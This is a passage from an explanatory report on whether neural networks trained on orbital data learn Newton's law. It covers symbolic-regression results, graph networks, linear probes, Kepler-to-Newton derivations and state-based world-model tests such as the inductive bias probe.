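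The search had a similar imbalance, because it penalised the absolute difference. Planets that are both heavier than 10⁻⁴ solar masses and closer than 3 AU make up about 1.6% of the simulated planets but account for about 80% of the summed force. A random draw of 1,000 points would contain about 16 of them, and the winning formula could easily change depending on which 16 were drawn. The similarity filter will have changed these proportions. Fitting the logarithm of the force would avoid the imbalance, since it treats a 10% error the same way for strong and weak forces.

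### The planet's hidden mass

The force on a planet depends on the planet's own mass, which can't be determined if the list contains only positions relative to the star. The planet's small pull on its star does affect those positions, but the relative acceleration is G(M + m)/r², so a planet of 0.001 solar masses around a star of 1.000 traces exactly the same path as a massless planet around a star of 1.001. The star's own small wobble would distinguish the two cases, but Liu and colleagues describe the star as fixed at the origin.

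*LLM-IDEA* (2026) builds a test world around the same difficulty. Two bodies attract each other under an invented law that includes a hidden property of each body. The law stays the same, but the hidden property is provably impossible to identify under one way of observing the bodies and can be identified under another. A learner fails in the first case because of the observations it received.

Hidden mass would not explain every error, however. A network that applied Newton's law perfectly but had to estimate the planet's mass would minimize squared error by using the average, about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ solar masses. Its predictions would then follow M/r², and the search should return a formula with the star's mass and the inverse square of the distance, missing only the planet's mass. None of the five formulas has this form.

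In principle, the two labelled moments that Vafa and colleagues supplied from each test system make up for its hidden mass. But to use them, the network has to store a separate constant for each of 1,000 orbits in its parameters during fine-tuning, and then retrieve the right one. Fine-tuning took 10,000 steps of 64 sequences, drawn from about 10,000, so each test system would come up about 64 times, with two labels each time. A network might have learned the inverse-square law and still fail to store the constants.

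The oracle didn't have this problem, because it received both masses as part of the true state. It may also have benefited from the filter, which kept the test points most similar to labelled training points. Those training points included two moments from each test orbit. A planet 30 AU from a Sun-like star moves about 0.022 AU in a week, which changes the force by at most 0.15%. So one of the oracle's two labelled examples may often have been the same planet a week or two earlier or later. Its success is therefore weak evidence of how a learner would do without the masses.

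The variant with two bodies of similar mass answers the objection better, because both masses can be inferred from the positions. In some of those systems, though, the inference is hard. For example, two bodies of 0.005 solar masses each, on circular orbits 20 AU apart, take about 890 years to complete an orbit, while a list of weekly positions for two bodies covers less than ten years. In that time, gravity bends each path by about 0.023 AU, less than the width of two 0.014 AU bins. The ratio of the masses is still easy to infer, but their sum, which sets the strength of the force, is not. The same system is much easier with six-month steps.

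Even so, the distance between the two bodies was always visible, and the formula from this variant, m₁/exp(r), gets the dependence on distance badly wrong. This is the better evidence that the fine-tuned network did not predict forces by Newton's law. The absolute penalty weakens this evidence a little, since an error at 20 AU adds almost nothing to the penalty. The evidence also doesn't bear on the disagreement between samples, because Vafa and colleagues report only one formula for the variant.

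### Published responses

Most responses to the study accept its negative result. Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to the way the network stores coordinates, and argue that such networks can learn Kepler's description instead of Newton's. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study*, a commentary for general readers, reports the conclusion without discussing the five samples.

Internò and colleagues object to the method because, in their replication, fine-tuning lowered the loss by discarding quantities that change along the orbit, such as speed and radius, and relying on constants such as mass. That would explain why three of the five formulas contain a mass and no distance. If they are right, the formulas reflect damage from fine-tuning rather than what the network learned from orbits.

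Vafa and colleagues don't appear to have replied to the criticism of fine-tuning, and no published response appears to question the step from five formulas to five laws. The argument about random draws and the estimates of noise and hidden mass are therefore this report's own analysis, based on the published settings. Running the missing controls would test them.

### The missing controls

Each control below needs only the fine-tuned network, the test set and the search program.

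| Control | One possible result | The opposite result |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the search on a single sample with new seeds | The formula is the same each time. The search is stable, and the differences come from which points were drawn. | The formulas differ. One sample could have produced five "laws", so the disagreement between galaxies is no evidence of a patchwork. |
| Fit all five samples together | One formula fits the pooled points about as well as the five fit their own. One description serves every sample. | The pooled fit is much worse. Each formula follows peculiarities of its own 1,000 points. |
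| Score each formula on the other four samples | Each does about as well away as at home. The five are interchangeable rough descriptions of one function. | Each does much worse away from home. The search overfitted. |
| Give the oracle errors as large as the network's | The search returns odd formulas for the oracle too. The five formulas reflect the size of the network's errors. | The search still returns Newton's law. The network's errors have a pattern, which could be a patchwork. |
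| Withhold the planet's mass from the oracle, but give it the two labels | It still leads to Newton's law. The task is fair, and the network's failure is its own. | It fails as well. The hidden mass explains part of the network's failure. |

The first control could follow *The Dynamics of Discoverability*, which runs five random starts on each of five data samples to separate variation between starts from variation between samples. Vafa and colleagues already ran three starts per sample and kept the best, so publishing all fifteen formulas would allow a first comparison without new searches.

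The fourth control depends on how the errors are made. Adding the same amount of random noise to every force would overwhelm the weak ones and barely change the strong ones, which may not match the network's errors. Shuffling the network's actual errors among points with similar true forces, then adding them to the oracle's predictions, would be a closer match. This keeps the size of the errors but destroys any pattern in them.

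Restricting the search would also help, up to a point. In their work on fluids, Internò and colleagues allowed PySR only basic arithmetic and imposed a very large penalty on formulas with inconsistent physical dimensions. They then tested the resulting formula on simulations outside the training range. A restriction like this would have excluded cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)). But a search that can return only sensible-looking formulas will return one even for a network with no sensible rule, so the main evidence has to come from the test on new simulations.

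None of these controls would find a patchwork if the samples are all random draws from one pool. The samples would have to come from different kinds of cases, such as stars below one solar mass in one group and stars above four in another. If the network switches rules with the star's mass, repeated draws within a group should give the same formula, and the two groups should give formulas that differ in more than their constants.

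## Can a network hold a correct law that a test for Newtonian force misses?

The five formulas came from a test for only Newtonian force. A network could fail that test and still hold a correct law, because a correct description of orbits doesn't have to include force. Researchers have found two kinds of network that hold correct laws in unfamiliar terms. Graph networks from 2020 and 2022 contained Newton's law, in one case in scrambled coordinates. Some of the transformers that Liu and colleagues trained in 2026 represented orbits by the shapes of their ellipses, and a probe could recover the force from these transformers only roughly.

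### Messages between particles

A graph network is a neural network for sets of objects that affect one another. Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (2020), trained graph networks on simulations of four or eight particles in two or three dimensions. The particles pulled or pushed one another by a known rule, such as gravity, electric charge or springs. From the current state of the system, the network had to predict every particle's acceleration, which it did in three steps:

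1. For each pair of particles, a small neural network takes the properties of both and returns a list of numbers, called a message from one particle to the other.
2. For each particle, the graph network adds up the incoming messages, component by component.
3. A second small network, the node model, takes the particle's own properties and the summed message and returns the acceleration.

In Newtonian physics, the message would be the force of one particle on another, the sum would be the net force, and the node model would divide that net force by the particle's mass. But the training penalised wrong accelerations and did not require the messages to be forces.

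Cranmer and colleagues compared four versions. The standard network sent messages with 100 components. The bottleneck network sent only as many components as the space had dimensions. The other two also had 100 components, but their training included a penalty for using them: the L1 version paid for the size of every component, and the KL version paid for every component that differed from random noise. The researchers then took the two or three components that varied most and tried to write each one as a linear combination of the true force components. These are the R² values:

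| Simulated force | Standard | Bottleneck | L1 | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity (1/r²), 2 dimensions | 0.004 | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.770 |
| Gravity (1/r²), 3 dimensions | 0.002 | 0.994 | 0.977 | 0.214 |
| Springs, 2 dimensions | 0.032 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.883 |
| Electric charges, 2 dimensions | 0.016 | 0.947 | 0.004 | 0.185 |

### Why the messages match the forces only up to a linear transformation

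The supplement to *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* contains a short argument for why compact messages end up as forces. Suppose the network predicts accelerations perfectly for any number of particles, and ignore mass. Let N be the node model, fₖ the force from neighbour k, and eₖ the message from that neighbour. With several neighbours, N(e₁ + e₂ + …) = f₁ + f₂ + …. With only one, N(eₖ) = fₖ. Putting the two together gives

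N(e₁ + e₂ + …) = N(e₁) + N(e₂) + …

A continuous function with this property is linear. If a message has as many components as the force, we can invert N, so each message is a linear transformation of the force. Training doesn't favor any of these transformations over the others, so the network ends up with an arbitrary one.

For example, a network might send (x + y, x − y) instead of the force (x, y). For the forces (1, 0) and (0, 2), the messages are (1, 1) and (2, −2), which add up to (3, −1). Half the sum of these two numbers is 1 and half their difference is 2, so the node model can recover the correct net force, (1, 2). A network that sent squares would fail, because pulls of 1 and 2 in the same direction would add up to 1 + 4 = 5, and the square root of 5 is about 2.24, while the correct net force is 3.

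The argument also suggests why the standard network scored close to zero. With 100 components, the node model can leave most of them unused, and the unused ones can hold anything. The force is then still a linear function of the whole message, but the message isn't a linear function of the force, which is the only relation Cranmer and colleagues tested. So the standard network could have learned the law despite scoring 0.004. The same is true of the L1 network, which scored 0.004 on electric charges, though it could also simply have failed to learn.

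### The formulas inside the graph networks

Cranmer and colleagues then ran symbolic regression on the message component that varied most. For gravity in three dimensions, the bottleneck network gave

message ≈ (0.021 × Δx × m₂ − 0.077 × Δy × m₂) / r³

Here Δx and Δy are the differences in position between the two particles, r is the distance between them, and m₂ is the mass of the particle that pulls. Apart from sign, gravity produces an acceleration of m₂Δx/r³ in the x direction and m₂Δy/r³ in the y direction, in the simulation's units. The message is 0.021 times the first minus 0.077 times the second. Someone looking for either component alone would not find it, but the weights are the same at every distance and for every mass, so one fixed translation turns the messages into Newton's law. The mass of the particle being pulled does not appear because it cancels out of the acceleration.

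The method didn't always work, and most failures came from networks without compact messages.

Another of their networks represented the law in terms of energy. Its messages were single numbers, and it computed motion from how the total energy changed with position and momentum, following the Hamiltonian form of mechanics. For electric charges, symbolic regression gave a message of 0.0019 × q₁q₂/r, where q₁ and q₂ are the charges. This falls as 1/r instead of 1/r², so a search for an inverse-square rule in the messages would have missed it. But the force comes from the slope of the energy, and the slope of 1/r is −1/r², so this energy gives an inverse-square force. The energy networks predicted about as well as the L1 networks.

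### Newton's law from thirty years of real orbits

Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, moved from simulated particles to real data. They used NASA's records of 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons) from January 1980 to January 2013, with one observation every 30 minutes. They trained on the first 30 years and kept the last three for validation.

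The network received the displacement between each pair of bodies but no masses. Each body had one adjustable number, which training fitted along with the network's parameters. Lemos and colleagues fixed the Sun's number at 1. They also replaced the node model with a division of each body's summed message by its number, which gave the body's acceleration. This is Newton's second law, F = ma, with the adjustable number as the mass. Because there was no node model to undo a scrambling of the messages, the messages had to be the forces themselves.

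The network's accelerations for the next step were off by around 0.2%, though its simulated orbits drifted away from the real ones after several months. Lemos and colleagues then ran PySR on 500 samples of the network's messages, with the learned masses and the displacements as inputs and only +, −, × and ÷ as operations. Of more than a hundred million formulas, the one with the highest score was

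F = −G × M₁M₂ × **r** / r³

where **r** is the displacement and r its length. This is Newton's law with a direction attached, and its size is GM₁M₂/r². It predicted the three validation years more accurately than the network it came from.

The learned masses were off by 9.1% on average. Replacing the message network with the formula and refitting the masses cut the error to 1.6%. The worst estimates were for bodies that hardly affect anything else in the data, such as Mercury and Venus, which have no moons. The hidden planet masses in the orbit study were a more extreme case of this problem.

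Lemos and colleagues may have succeeded partly because they divided each error by the size of the true acceleration, so that a weak pull counted as much as a strong one. In the orbit study, Vafa and colleagues used plain squared error on the force magnitudes, which the few strongest forces dominate.

The graph networks also had a lot of physics built in. Their design assumes that forces act between pairs and add up. Lemos and colleagues imposed Newton's third law by making the message from one body to another the exact negative of the message back. They fed in displacements, so that the location of the whole system made no difference, and rotated the data at random during training, so that its orientation made little difference. They also wrote distances as logarithms. The networks only had to learn how the force depends on the masses and the displacement, and Lemos and colleagues say the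 discovery was possible only with these assumptions. Their result shows that a network can hold the law in a form that a direct comparison with the force would miss. It doesn't show that a transformer would find Newton's law from a flat list of coordinates, because the transformer would not have these assumptions built in.

### Why the orbit transformer had a poor map of space

Liu and colleagues wanted to know why the orbit transformer had not learned such a law, and how to change that with as little built-in physics as possible. They began with the released network, where a linear probe recovers a coordinate from its embedding with an R² of only about 0.86. When they plotted a circular orbit along the probe's best directions, the points formed four fuzzy clouds, one for each quarter of the circle, with little order inside each.

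To find out what controls the quality of the map, they trained small transformers on sine waves, which swing back and forth as a planet's X coordinate does. They varied the number of bins V and the number of training tokens D, and the share of the variation that the probe failed to explain followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

Doubling the number of bins multiplies the unexplained share by about 2.5, and doubling the data divides it by about 2.2. With 7,000 bins, as in the orbit study, extra data helped less and less. Cutting the bins to 128 helped far more, and making the embeddings longer than about eight numbers hardly helped.

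The other remedy is to drop the bins and feed in the coordinates as ordinary numbers, which Vafa and colleagues had found to work less well. Liu and colleagues found out why using a simpler dataset. Each list in it gives 100 positions, at equal time steps, of one planet orbiting a fixed star. Eccentricities range from 0 to 0.8 and semi-major axes from 0.5 to 2, and the star's gravitational strength, GM, is always 1. A transformer trained on these numbers made small errors at first, but when it continued an orbit from its own predictions, the errors grew quickly and the planet often fell into the star or flew off.

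The fix was to add random noise to the past positions while still training the network to predict the correct next position, so that it learned to recover from a slightly wrong history. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 worked best. Continuous coordinates beat bins at every amount of data when the noise was well chosen. Without noise, bins could win when there was a lot of data, which was the situation in the orbit study.

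### Two past positions or a hundred

Continuous coordinates and noise were not enough to produce a precise representation of force. For that, Liu and colleagues had to limit the context length, the number of past positions that the transformer can use. They chose 2 because Newton's law needs only two positions when the time step Δt is short:

Pᵢ₊₁ ≈ 2Pᵢ − Pᵢ₋₁ − GM × Pᵢ × Δt² / r³

Here Pᵢ is the planet's position at step i, measured from the star, and r is its distance. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last adds the star's pull. With a hundred positions, one can also predict the next by fitting an ellipse to all of them and continuing along it.

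They ran linear probes on every layer and kept the best result for each quantity. For the force, they probed its size and its two components. For the ellipse, they probed the semi-major axis, the semi-minor axis (half the shortest diameter) and the Laplace–Runge–Lenz vector, which points toward the place of closest approach and gets longer with eccentricity.

| Context length | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
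|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The typical error is about 3% of the spread at an R² of 0.999 and about 32% at an R² of 0.9. At intermediate context lengths, the representation moved steadily from one description to the other as the length grew, although a caption in the paper's appendix swaps the two ends.

The networks with long contexts predicted orbits better. Liu and colleagues think this is because an ellipse fitted to many points is less affected by noise than a speed calculated from two. Long histories must help even more with the orbit study's binned data. A planet 30 AU from a Sun-like star moves less than two bin widths in a week, so two neighbouring observations give only a rough idea of its speed. In the same week the star's pull shifts the planet by about 0.00002 AU, roughly a thousandth of a bin, so a network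 can detect that pull only by comparing positions many weeks apart.

The score of 0.9 for force at context length 100 could come from a network that stores the ellipse's parameters and the planet's position precisely, because force is a nonlinear function of these quantities and the probe is linear. GM is 1 in every list, so Newton's variables and Kepler's determine each other, and both networks received enough information for both descriptions. The probes show which quantities each network stores in linear form.

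Internò and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from a similar number. In their copy of the orbit transformer, which used bins and a long context, a linear probe of the ninth block predicted the force with a correlation of 0.91, against 0.45 for a linear fit to the raw inputs. They conclude that the network encoded the force, though imperfectly. But a correlation of 0.91 corresponds to an R² of about 0.83, which is no better than the score of the network that Liu and colleagues call Keplerian. The comparison is loose because the data and the forces differ, but both results are consistent with a network that stores something else from which force can be roughly decoded. Internò and colleagues also found that early blocks encoded the force only nonlinearly, and that the encoding became linear deeper in the network. This weakens the argument from the embeddings, since a poor map at the input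 doesn't rule out a better one later.

### From an ellipse to a force

A network that predicts orbits with Kepler's laws holds enough information to determine the force, up to a factor of the planet's own mass. Newton worked out the connection and sent it to the astronomer Edmond Halley in 1684. The derivation takes a few lines in modern notation.

Kepler's first law gives the distance r at each angle α from the closest approach:

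1/r = (1 + e cos α) / p, with p = a(1 − e²)

Under Kepler's second law, h = r² × dα/dt is constant. In one period T, the line from the star to the planet sweeps out the whole ellipse, whose area is πa²√(1 − e²), so h = 2πa²√(1 − e²) / T.

1. The acceleration at right angles to the line from the star is (1/r) × dh/dt. Since h is constant, this is zero, and the whole acceleration lies along the line.
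2. Differentiating the first law gives dr/dt = (h/p) × e sin α. Differentiating again gives d²r/dt² = h²/(p r²) × e cos α.
3. The acceleration along the line is d²r/dt² − r(dα/dt)². The second term equals h²/r³, which by the first law is h²/(p r²) × (1 + e cos α). When we subtract it, the parts with e cos α cancel and −h²/(p r²) remains. The minus sign means that the acceleration points towards the star.
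4. When we put in the values of h and p, the factor 1 − e² cancels too:

acceleration = 4π²a³ / (T²r²), towards the focus where the star is

The result is Newton's inverse-square law, derived from the shape and timing of an orbit alone. By Kepler's third law, 4π²a³/T² is one constant per star, and it equals GM. Here is the map applied to four orbits around two stars:

| Orbit | a (AU) | T (years) | a³/T² | r (AU) | Acceleration (AU per year²) |
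|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury, near its closest approach | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.0 | 0.31 | 410 |
| Jupiter, at its average distance | 5.20 | 11.86 | 1.0 | 5.20 | 1.46 |
| Planet of a star of 4 Suns | 1 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 1 | 158 |
| Second planet of the same star | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 5 | 6.3 |

The map has no setting that depends on the solar system. Its inputs change from orbit to orbit, but the function stays the same, as a translation map requires. A network that applied Kepler's laws in the same way to every system would therefore hold one law under the working definition, with GM as its context constant. Whether a single map fits a real network is a separate question, which can be tested on systems that were not used to fit the map.

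The derivation also shows that using Kepler's variables can't explain every failure. In the test with force arrows, the length of each arrow is (a(1 − e)/r)² in Kepler's variables. A Keplerian network has a, e and r, so it could compute the length with a short formula, though fine-tuning would still have to find that formula from a few labels. The direction is even easier because it depends only on where the planet is relative to the star, which any network that continues an ellipse around the star has to represent. Yet in the similar test by Christou and colleagues, the plain network's arrows often pointed the wrong way. Either the network was not coherently Keplerian, or fine-tuning destroyed or failed to use the information it had.

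Another result from Christou and colleagues suggests that networks don't automatically translate Kepler's description into forces. They trained some of their transformers to also report each planet's angular momentum, which is Kepler's constant h times a mass. The average error of the orbit forecasts over five training runs fell from 0.86 to 0.14 AU², and the error fell in all five. But the added training didn't reliably help the networks learn forces when they were fine-tuned on a few force labels.

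### How much the context-length experiment can show

Liu and colleagues trained new networks on a simplified task, so their result doesn't show that the transformer of Vafa and colleagues had learned Kepler's laws. They themselves diagnosed that network as lacking a good map of space. The title of Liu's blog post about the paper implies that transformers in general learn Kepler's laws, which goes further than the experiment.

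The most important simplification is that GM is always 1, so the force on a planet depends only on its current position and a network never has to infer a context constant. In the orbit study the star's mass varies tenfold, so a context length of 2 could not work. Two positions give a velocity, but inferring the star's mass requires the change in velocity, which takes a third position. The simplified task also has a single time step. Half the lists in the orbit study have six-month steps, during which Mercury orbits the Sun about twice, so the short-step formula would be useless for it.

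The probes could find only quantities that the researchers chose in advance, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, and a linear probe doesn't show that the network uses what the probe reads. So "Newtonian" and "Keplerian" here describe what is easy to read from each network. The pattern is still informative because the same architecture produced both results, depending on how much of the past it received as input.

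### Does a Keplerian model count as a world model?

A world model is, roughly, an internal account of how a domain works. Whether Kepler's laws qualify is disputed, and Liu has argued both sides. In the blog post he says that people predict the flight of a ball without solving Newton's equations, and that several world models can do equally well when the only task is to predict planetary motion. On this view the Keplerian network has a valid world model, though not Newton's. In the paper, however, he and his co-authors describe the Keplerian network as a curve-fitter that effectively memorises its training distribution, and in the ICML version they call the Newtonian model the "veridical" one.

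"Memorises" seems too strong. The word applies to the free curves that Freeborn fitted to Mars, but his Keplerian system carries over to other planets and derives the observed angles from an arrangement of the planets in space, which he counts as a greater degree of understanding.

Vafa and colleagues give a better reason for doubt. They write that Kepler's model could neither explain why planets follow ellipses nor be applied to problems other than predicting their paths. The derivation above partly weakens the second point, because it gets accelerations from the ellipse. Kepler's model also fares better under their formal definition than in their prose. The definition describes a world model by its state map. For a single light planet with known GM, Kepler's variables and Newton's determine each other, so two inputs share a Keplerian state exactly when they share a Newtonian one, leaving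 aside the planet's own mass.

The answer then depends on the domain. Every orbit in the orbit study's main simulations is an exact ellipse, so a network that applied Kepler's laws throughout would be correct in every context. Outside that domain, the formula 4π²a³/(T²r²) can fail. For example, it can't be applied to a comet that passes the Sun once and leaves, because the comet has no period. This is easy to repair, since the comet's path is a hyperbola, which obeys the same equation for 1/r with e greater than 1, and the intermediate result h²/(p r²) still gives the right acceleration.

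Kepler's laws break down further when there is a third body. When Jupiter passes Saturn, it pulls on Saturn with about half a percent of the Sun's force, and Saturn's ellipse slowly changes. Astronomers still describe such a planet by an ellipse, the one it would follow if the other planets' pulls stopped at that moment. But Kepler's laws say that this ellipse stays fixed, and working out how it changes requires the force between the planets and a rule for adding forces. The graph networks had that rule built in, but Kepler's three laws don't include it. This is why Liu suggests training on more varied systems, including chaotic ones, if the aim is a network that holds Newton's law. When every system in the data follows an ellipse, training for good predictions doesn't favor Newton's description over Kepler's.

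## Can a test work without naming the law's variables?

A probe can only find the variables it was designed to look for. Liu and colleagues had to think of ellipses before they could recognise a network that describes orbits by their ellipses, and a network with a correct law in variables that nobody has thought of would fail every such probe. Another kind of test avoids this problem by checking whether the network treats two inputs as the same situation, which doesn't require knowing how the network describes that situation. The translation map between Newton's variables and Kepler's is reversible, so two inputs that share a state in one set also share a state in the other, and the test gives the same result whichever variables the network uses.

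### Same state, same continuations

The idea comes from automata theory, the study of simple abstract machines that read one symbol at a time. A finite automaton has a finite set of states and a fixed rule for moving between them. In the late 1950s, John Myhill and Anil Nerode found a way to define a state by its future. Two histories s₁ and s₂ are equivalent if, for every continuation x,

s₁x is legal exactly when s₂x is legal

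A finite automaton can recognise the legal sequences only if histories fall into a finite number of equivalence classes, and the smallest such automaton has one state per class.

*Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates this with parity. Suppose a string of 0s and 1s is legal if it has an even number of 1s. The histories 10 and 111 both have an odd number of 1s, so any continuation that makes one legal also makes the other legal, which means they share a state, whatever we call it.

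Applied to orbits, this definition keeps the star's mass in the state but leaves out the planet's own mass, which doesn't affect its path.

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) turned this definition into a test for sequence models. Earlier tests usually counted how often the network's top prediction was a legal next move. They prove that a network with exactly the right set of next moves after every history has recovered the automaton, but a network that is nearly always right may have recovered nothing. In their example, a version of Connect-4, players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 disks, a player who picks columns at random, without looking at the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

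Their two scores therefore use longer continuations:

- **Compression.** Take two histories that lead to the same state. Sample 30 continuations that the network accepts after one of them, and check that it also accepts them after the other. A single rejection counts as a failure.
- **Distinction.** Take two histories that lead to different states, and find the shortest continuations that are legal after one but not the other. Recall is the share of these that the network also separates. Precision is the share of the network's own separating continuations that are real.

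A network "accepts" a continuation if it gives every step a probability above 1%.

### Taxi routes in Manhattan

The best-known application uses a street map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections. The researchers took the start and end points of real taxi rides, generated routes between them, and trained transformers to predict the next turn. The state is the current intersection together with the destination. They trained one transformer only on shortest routes, another on shortest routes with street lengths randomly altered to imitate traffic, and a third on random walks.

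| Training routes | Legal next turn | Intersection read by a linear probe | Compression | Distinction (precision, recall) | Valid routes without detours | Valid routes with 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35, 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.08 |
| Shortest, altered lengths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37, 0.24 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99, 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

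For the last column, the researchers replaced each turn with a random legal one 10% of the time. The networks trained on shortest routes, which had found nearly perfect routes without these replacements, almost never reached the destination by a valid route.

The compression score is strict, because one rejected continuation out of 30 is enough to fail. A score of 0.50 doesn't mean that half the map is missing, and the network with that score handled detours well. The other two networks did badly on both scores and on the detours, which is much stronger evidence that their maps were incoherent.

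The table also shows how little a linear probe can establish. The probe read the right intersection from the activations more than 90% of the time, but the networks often gave different continuations for two routes to the same place. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) makes the same point about networks that predict their own internal codes. It defines such a network as faithful if different states always get different codes and the learned dynamics on the codes match the real ones, whatever variables the codes use. A decoder that reads the state well supports the first condition but doesn't guarantee it.

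Vafa and colleagues also tested two networks trained on the board game Othello. The network trained on championship games scored 0.00 on compression, and the one trained on randomly generated games scored 0.98, though both had looked equally good on the older tests. As with the taxi routes, the network trained on varied data without a strategy was more coherent.

### The inductive bias probe, step by step

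The compression and distinction scores need a finite automaton, and they cover only the task the network was trained on. In the 2025 study that produced the five force formulas, Vafa and colleagues studied how a network handles new tasks. A learner with only a few examples has to guess the rest, and its inductive bias is the kind of function it tends to guess. If a network has learned the right states, they reason, its guesses should be functions of those states. They don't score the guesses for accuracy, since many functions fit the same few examples.

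For a finite set of states, the inductive bias probe works like this:

1. Propose a state map φ. For Othello, φ turns a list of moves into a board.
2. Invent a task by tossing a coin for each state and labelling it 0 or 1. Inputs in the same state always get the same label.
3. Draw 100 labelled inputs and fine-tune a copy of the pretrained network on them.
4. Go back to the pretrained network and repeat with a new task, until there are 100 fine-tuned copies.
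5. Give all the copies the same held-out inputs and compare their answers, pair by pair.

Write m_D(x) for the answer to input x from the copy fine-tuned on dataset D. The inductive bias towards respecting state, R-IB, and towards distinguishing state, D-IB, are

R-IB = P( m_D(xᵢ) = m_D(xⱼ) ), over pairs with φ(xᵢ) = φ(xⱼ)

D-IB = 1 − P( m_D(xᵢ) = m_D(xⱼ) ), over pairs with φ(xᵢ) ≠ φ(xⱼ)

P is the share of cases over all pairs and datasets. R-IB is low if the network gives different answers to inputs that share a state, and D-IB is low if it gives the same answers to inputs in different states.

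Suppose a walker starts at position 1 on a line and can move left, stay or move right. Take four inputs. "Right" and "right, stay" both end at position 2, and "right, right" and "right, right, stay" both end at position 3. There are four ways to label the two positions, so we use four tasks. An invented network gives these answers:

| Labels of positions 2 and 3 | Right | Right, stay | Right, right | Right, right, stay |
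|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | **0** | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The answer in bold is the only mistake. Two pairs of inputs share a position, which gives 8 comparisons over the four tasks. The answers match in 7 of them, so R-IB is 7/8 = 0.875. Four pairs have different positions, which gives 16 comparisons. The answers differ in 6, so D-IB is 6/16 = 0.375.

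Even a perfect network gets a raw D-IB of only 0.5, because two different states receive the same coin-toss label half the time. Vafa and colleagues rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. They don't print the conversion, but the natural one is 2 × R-IB − 1 and 2 × D-IB. Here is what it gives for five invented networks:

| Network | R-IB, rescaled | D-IB, rescaled |
|---|---|---|
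| Answers by position | 1 | 1 |
| Makes the one mistake above | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Gives every input the same answer | 1 | 0 |
| Guesses at random | 0 | 1 |
| Looks only at the last move | 0 | 0.5 |

Neither score means much alone, since a network can get a perfect R-IB by ignoring its input and a perfect D-IB by guessing.

The calculation doesn't depend on how the network represents a position. Vafa and colleagues contrast this with linear probes of Othello networks, which give different results depending on whether the researcher labels tiles by color (black or white) or by owner (current player or opponent). The two descriptions group the same histories together, so R-IB and D-IB are the same for both.

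### From equal states to similar states

Two planets almost never have exactly the same position, velocity and star, so for orbits Vafa and colleagues replace "the same answer" with "a predictable answer". The extrapolative predictability of two inputs is

Î(xᵢ, xⱼ) = − min over h of the average over D of ℓ( h(m_D(xᵢ)), m_D(xⱼ) )

The loss ℓ measures the error, and h is any function from an allowed family that converts one answer into a guess at the other. In the orbit experiment, h leaves the answer unchanged and ℓ is the squared difference. Suppose three fine-tuned copies answer 0.2, 0.9 and −0.5 for one planet and 0.3, 0.7 and −0.4 for another. The squared differences are 0.01, 0.04 and 0.01, and their mean is 0.02, so Î is −0.02. If the copies answer −0.8, 0.4 and 0.5 for a third planet, its Î with the first is −0.75. The copies give similar answers for the first two planets and different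 answers for the third.

To know how similar the answers ought to be, the researchers fit an oracle to each dataset. The oracle chooses the best-fitting function g of the true state φ(x) from a family G of admissible functions, such as linear ones. The same formula, applied to the oracle's answers, gives I*(xᵢ, xⱼ). The final score groups the pairs of inputs by I* and averages the network's Î within each group:

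IB(s₁, s₂) = average of Î(xᵢ, xⱼ) over pairs with s₁ ≤ I*(xᵢ, xⱼ) ≤ s₂

A network that extrapolates like the oracle lies on the diagonal of a graph of its score against the oracle's. In practice, Vafa and colleagues plot the distances between answers, sorted into 20 bins.

When there are finitely many states, the labels are coin tosses and the family G contains every possible function, the oracle's predictability takes only two values, one for equal states and one for different states. The general score then reduces to R-IB and, apart from a sign change, to D-IB.

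### What the probe found for orbits

The Newtonian state in this experiment was a list of six numbers for the masses, the relative position and the relative velocity. Each task was a weighted sum of the six. To choose the weights, Vafa and colleagues drew 50 random sets and kept the one whose outputs best preserved the ranking of distances between states. They labelled one moment in each of 100 sequences, fine-tuned a copy of the orbit transformer on those labels, and repeated this 100 times. The oracle was either a linear model or a very small neural network, and the results were similar with both.

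The transformer's curve lay far from the diagonal. The model often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states, and different answers for orbits in very similar states. The paper graphs this result but gives no summary number.

An easier version of the test used the transformer trained on two bodies of similar mass. Fine-tuning gave its copies two labelled moments from each sequence, and they had to fill in the rest, so they could infer constants such as the masses. The points still clustered away from the diagonal.

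The criticism of fine-tuning by Internò and colleagues also applies here, though less directly, because they fine-tuned their copy of the orbit transformer on forces and not on random weighted sums. They also found that fine-tuning can err in the opposite direction. On simulated supernovae, none of their networks had learned to predict well, and linear probes of the frozen networks gave correlations of only about 0.2 or less. After full fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.71, evidently because the extra training had taught the network the new task. A good score after fine-tuning therefore doesn't prove that the network already had the knowledge.

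Vafa and colleagues define a foundation model as a learning algorithm that takes a dataset and returns a function, so how the network changes during fine-tuning is part of what they want to measure. This is reasonable if people will use the network by fine-tuning it. But it means the orbit result supports only the narrower conclusion that this transformer, fine-tuned in this way, doesn't extrapolate by Newtonian state. The pretrained network may still hold that state.

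### Lattices and Othello

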